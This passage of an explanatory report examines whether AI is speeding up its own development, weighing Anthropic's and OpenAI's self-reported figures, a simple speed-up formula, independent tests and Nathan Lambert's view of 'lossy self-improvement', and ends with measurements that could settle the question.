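| Efficiency gain by then, high ceiling | 256× | 10,000× | 1 million× | 100 million× |

In this model, the loop's starting strength determines how much progress speeds up, and the height of the ceiling determines how far progress gets before it slows. If the loop starts just above the threshold, progress hardly accelerates, even with a high ceiling. But this acceleration is measured from the pace when AI first takes over the research, which could already be several times the human pace. After the acceleration ends, progress continues at a falling rate.

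Burtsev chose his numbers to illustrate the mechanism and does not estimate the real ceiling. He also applies the ceiling only to a given approach to AI. A new architecture could raise it and start another burst, much as the turbojet did for aircraft speed.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought model how many years of progress could fit into one year. The model requires an estimate of how much software can still improve before it reaches its limits. Any such estimate is speculative, because nobody has observed software close to those limits. The human brain is an obvious point of comparison, but estimates of how much computation it performs differ by several orders of magnitude, and it may not be the best possible learner.

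Some parts of the software have limits that engineers can calculate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Learning algorithms have no known limit of this kind.

Past progress gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement there can be. If the estimate of 22,000-fold progress is right, language models in 2012 had room for more than 14 doublings of efficiency. At the small scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the gains came to fewer than seven doublings. The room therefore seems to depend on the available compute, so a loop on fixed hardware could reach its ceiling much sooner than the historical record suggests.

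## Evidence from AI laboratories' own research

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the first signs should appear at the companies that build it. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of its code and leads about a quarter of its research and development. But the company estimated in August 2026 that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. Nearly all such figures come from AI companies, and outsiders can check few of them.

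### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic self-reported every figure in this table. The first four come from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
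| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1× (2024) | 8× (second quarter of 2026) |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× (April 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic can't trace every line to its author, and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from other programs, so Claude's true share may be higher than the table shows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier made a looser claim, that AI was writing 90 percent of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this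 was true of only a minority of teams, and that the company-wide average was closer to 50 percent.

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much faster the work goes. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 percent of it, the remaining fifth is still 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024. Most of Claude's code therefore added to the old output rather than replacing it. Some of it was work nobody would otherwise have done, such as 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

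The 26 percent comes from a new R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90 percent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, but none had reached AL5.

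Anthropic used its own models to rate its AI R&D work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the resulting index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, although the index measures who does the work and not how fast it goes.

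The index is also easy to extrapolate badly. If the share kept multiplying by 26 every six months, it would pass 100 percent in November 2026, which is impossible. A logistic curve through the same two points reaches about 92 percent in February 2027 and then flattens because the scale has a maximum, as benchmark scores do. Two measurements can't establish either curve.

### Experiments with a score, and choices without one

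The training-program test measures a narrower skill. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast, but the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns that the result doesn't represent a speed-up in real training.

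Claude also did well on a more open-ended problem from AI safety, training a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

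Judgment about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's next step or the person's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent five months later.

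The 64 percent comes from 129 moments that Anthropic selected because the person's choice could have been better, though Cunningham and colleagues list it among the best evidence for acceleration. On another 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Assuming both rates hold generally, Claude would make better choices than the researchers overall only if more than about two thirds of the researchers' decisions could have been better. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

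### Why research is less than twice as fast

In a March 2026 survey of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a fourfold gain in productivity. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August risk report describes research as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast.

Overestimation probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than four. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, points out that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. An influential 2025 METR study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, though it tested much weaker systems.

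The two figures could also both be right, because research has the same limit as a program that can only partly be split among cores. If AI does a share s of the work m times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

The table applies this to two speed-ups. The share refers to the time the work took before AI.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
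|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed if AI does it 4 times as fast | 1.2× | 1.6× | 2.3× | 3.1× |
| Research speed if AI does it 52 times as fast | 1.3× | 1.96× | 3.8× | 8.5× |

If waiting for experiments, checking results and choosing directions used to take half of research time, making everything else 52 times faster would still not double the overall pace. Claude could therefore write 80 percent of the code and lead a quarter of the work while research as a whole became less than twice as fast.

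Anthropic has already run into this limit. Engineers produce code faster than people can review it, and staff come up with more ideas than the company can pursue. Wiblin argues that coding takes up less of employees' time as AI takes it over, so further progress in coding will speed up research less and less unless AI also takes over the other work.

A gain of less than twofold is not entirely reassuring, because research could still accelerate sharply as AI takes over the last few human tasks, after years of seemingly modest gains. Under the same formula, with a 52-fold speed-up on the work AI does, raising AI's share from 75 to 90 percent more than doubles the overall pace. In its review, METR also criticises the earlier risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it.

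Even a measured doubling would not show what caused it. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's June report doesn't separate the effect of AI-assisted research from the effects of more compute, more data and human researchers. All of these grew at the same time.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

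More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still required human intervention, according to Help Net Security (2026). The agents therefore succeeded without help on fewer than half of the tasks of that length that they attempted.

That is much worse than METR's measurements suggest. GPT-6 Astra has a reported 40-hour horizon, so by METR's formula it should complete about 84 percent of six-hour tasks unaided. OpenAI's figure may include weaker models, and some of the tasks in which people stepped in might have succeeded without help. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that everyday research is considerably harder for AI than METR's tasks.

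Retrying failed tasks doesn't remove the need for people either. Wiblin describes a METR rule of thumb that an AI with a 50% overall success rate on a set of tasks completes about a third of them on every attempt, a third on some attempts, and a third on none. More attempts help only with the second group.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam argues that the expected acceleration is missing, citing an OpenAI chart that Naam reads as showing no growth in the length of the real research tasks its AI handles. However, the length of real tasks also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. Someone who runs twenty agents on short tasks may get more done than someone who runs one agent on a long task, so the total amount of work could grow even if task length stays flat.

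### Checks from outside the companies

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports one of the few independent tests of open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the two studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

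Two papers are too few to estimate how often AI research fails, and newer models may do better. But the result fits Anthropic's safety experiment, in which the agents had a score to improve. The NeurIPS questions had no score, so the agents also had to judge which findings were worthwhile. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar difference in the companies' own test reports. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

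Other findings differ on where AI's weakness lies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 language researchers, in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. They also cite a review of four attempts at fully autonomous research, which found problems with both how ideas were chosen and how they were carried out. An idea can look good to an expert and still produce no useful results, so ratings alone are weak evidence that AI can choose research directions.

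In ordinary software development, a large increase in coding can produce a much smaller increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. AI companies differ from ordinary software firms in that much of their code runs experiments and never reaches a customer, but the study is still a good reason not to treat lines of code as a measure of research progress.

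### Two readings of the same figures

Amodei concluded in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Three months earlier, Anthropic had written in a report that "we are not there yet". The two statements can be consistent, because the report used the term only for AI that designs and builds its successor entirely by itself. METR has found that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others require growth faster than exponential. Recursive self-improvement in the broadest sense is clearly happening, but that doesn't show whether progress will accelerate.

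Anthropic's June report argues that AI will probably speed up AI research, even if it never learns to choose research directions well. Revolutionary ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. According to the report, Claude is already good at this kind of work, so each researcher can steer far more of it than before.

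This would certainly speed up research, but the report goes too far in claiming that it implies "compounding acceleration". If humans still had to do a fixed share of the work, that share would limit the gains, so it would have to keep shrinking for the gains to compound. The report considers whether its exponential trends will turn out to be S-curves, and calls this unlikely because no measured capability has slowed so far. This is weak evidence against a ceiling that may still be far away.

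The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects much of the benefit to be lost. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he says a runaway loop requires that AI can keep improving itself, that each generation brings larger gains than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, for three reasons.

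The first is that AI is best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. A leading model has to be good at many things at once, and Lambert says most of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent without making the model worse at something else. Software to design neural networks automatically caused great excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed how he worked.

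He also expects diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel. A researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day. The agents also tend to try the same solutions because they resemble one another. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026, so a company can keep that many busy, but it is unknown whether the last 10,000 contributed much.

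Lambert's remaining reason is that people will keep deciding who gets expensive compute. He calls this a minor source of friction but doubts that any company would let AI spend billions of dollars on experiments without supervision.

Experts were already divided over this before the 2026 figures appeared. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants considered dramatic acceleration possible, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of existing research software. The new figures weaken the second view much more for engineering than for the choice of research directions.

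### What each reading predicts for 2027

Anthropic expects that in 2027 AI will become capable of tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend in time horizons continues. According to Exame, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, wrote in a September 2026 paper that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months.

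These forecasts don't depend on any further acceleration. If horizons start at 40 hours in September 2026 and keep doubling every four months, they reach about 320 hours, or two months of full-time work, a year later. By mid-2028, they reach about nine months of work. But the forecasts require success on METR's tasks to carry over to research, which the results from OpenAI and from Kirgis and colleagues make doubtful.

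Clark made a stronger prediction in May 2026, giving a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. For that to happen on time, AI would probably have to make visible progress during 2027 in choosing research directions.

Lambert thinks the period of lossy self-improvement will last a few years. He expects AI to take over most engineering and many small experiments, and researchers to get more done, but the best researchers to still make the important choices. He also expects each additional agent to add less than the last. If Naam's reading also holds, the length of real research tasks that AI handles will keep growing much more slowly than METR's time horizons.

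Both sides therefore expect Claude to write more code and lead more of Anthropic's work, so a rise in the index from 26 to 80 percent in 2027 would not show which side was right. A better test is whether AI progress speeds up by more than the growth in compute and staff can explain.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish to make this test possible. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies. Outsiders estimate it by comparing models' abilities with the compute used to train them, but companies have disclosed little about training compute since 2024. Efficiency should grow faster than its past rate of roughly threefold a year if the feedback loop is getting stronger, but at a steady or falling rate if Lambert is right, even as AI does more of the work.

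Faster growth in efficiency would not be enough alone, because companies might be spending more on research. The list therefore also includes how they divide their research budgets between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Separate figures for researchers and engineers would help too, because total headcount includes people who do neither job.

Another request is for direct evidence of what AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances it produced. Companies could also give real training problems to people, AI agents and mixed teams, and compare what each achieves on the same budget. This would test Lambert's claim about diminishing returns. If doubling spending on agents kept producing large gains, his second reason would be wrong.

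Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model speeds up research. Some researchers would get a better model and others would keep the old one. The result could be compared with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of a 15 percent gain per index point. Unlike a survey, a trial wouldn't depend on people guessing how they would have worked without AI.

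Companies have a commercial reason to keep much of this data secret. According to METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted parts of it because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But access did not end the disagreement over what the data mean, since much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.
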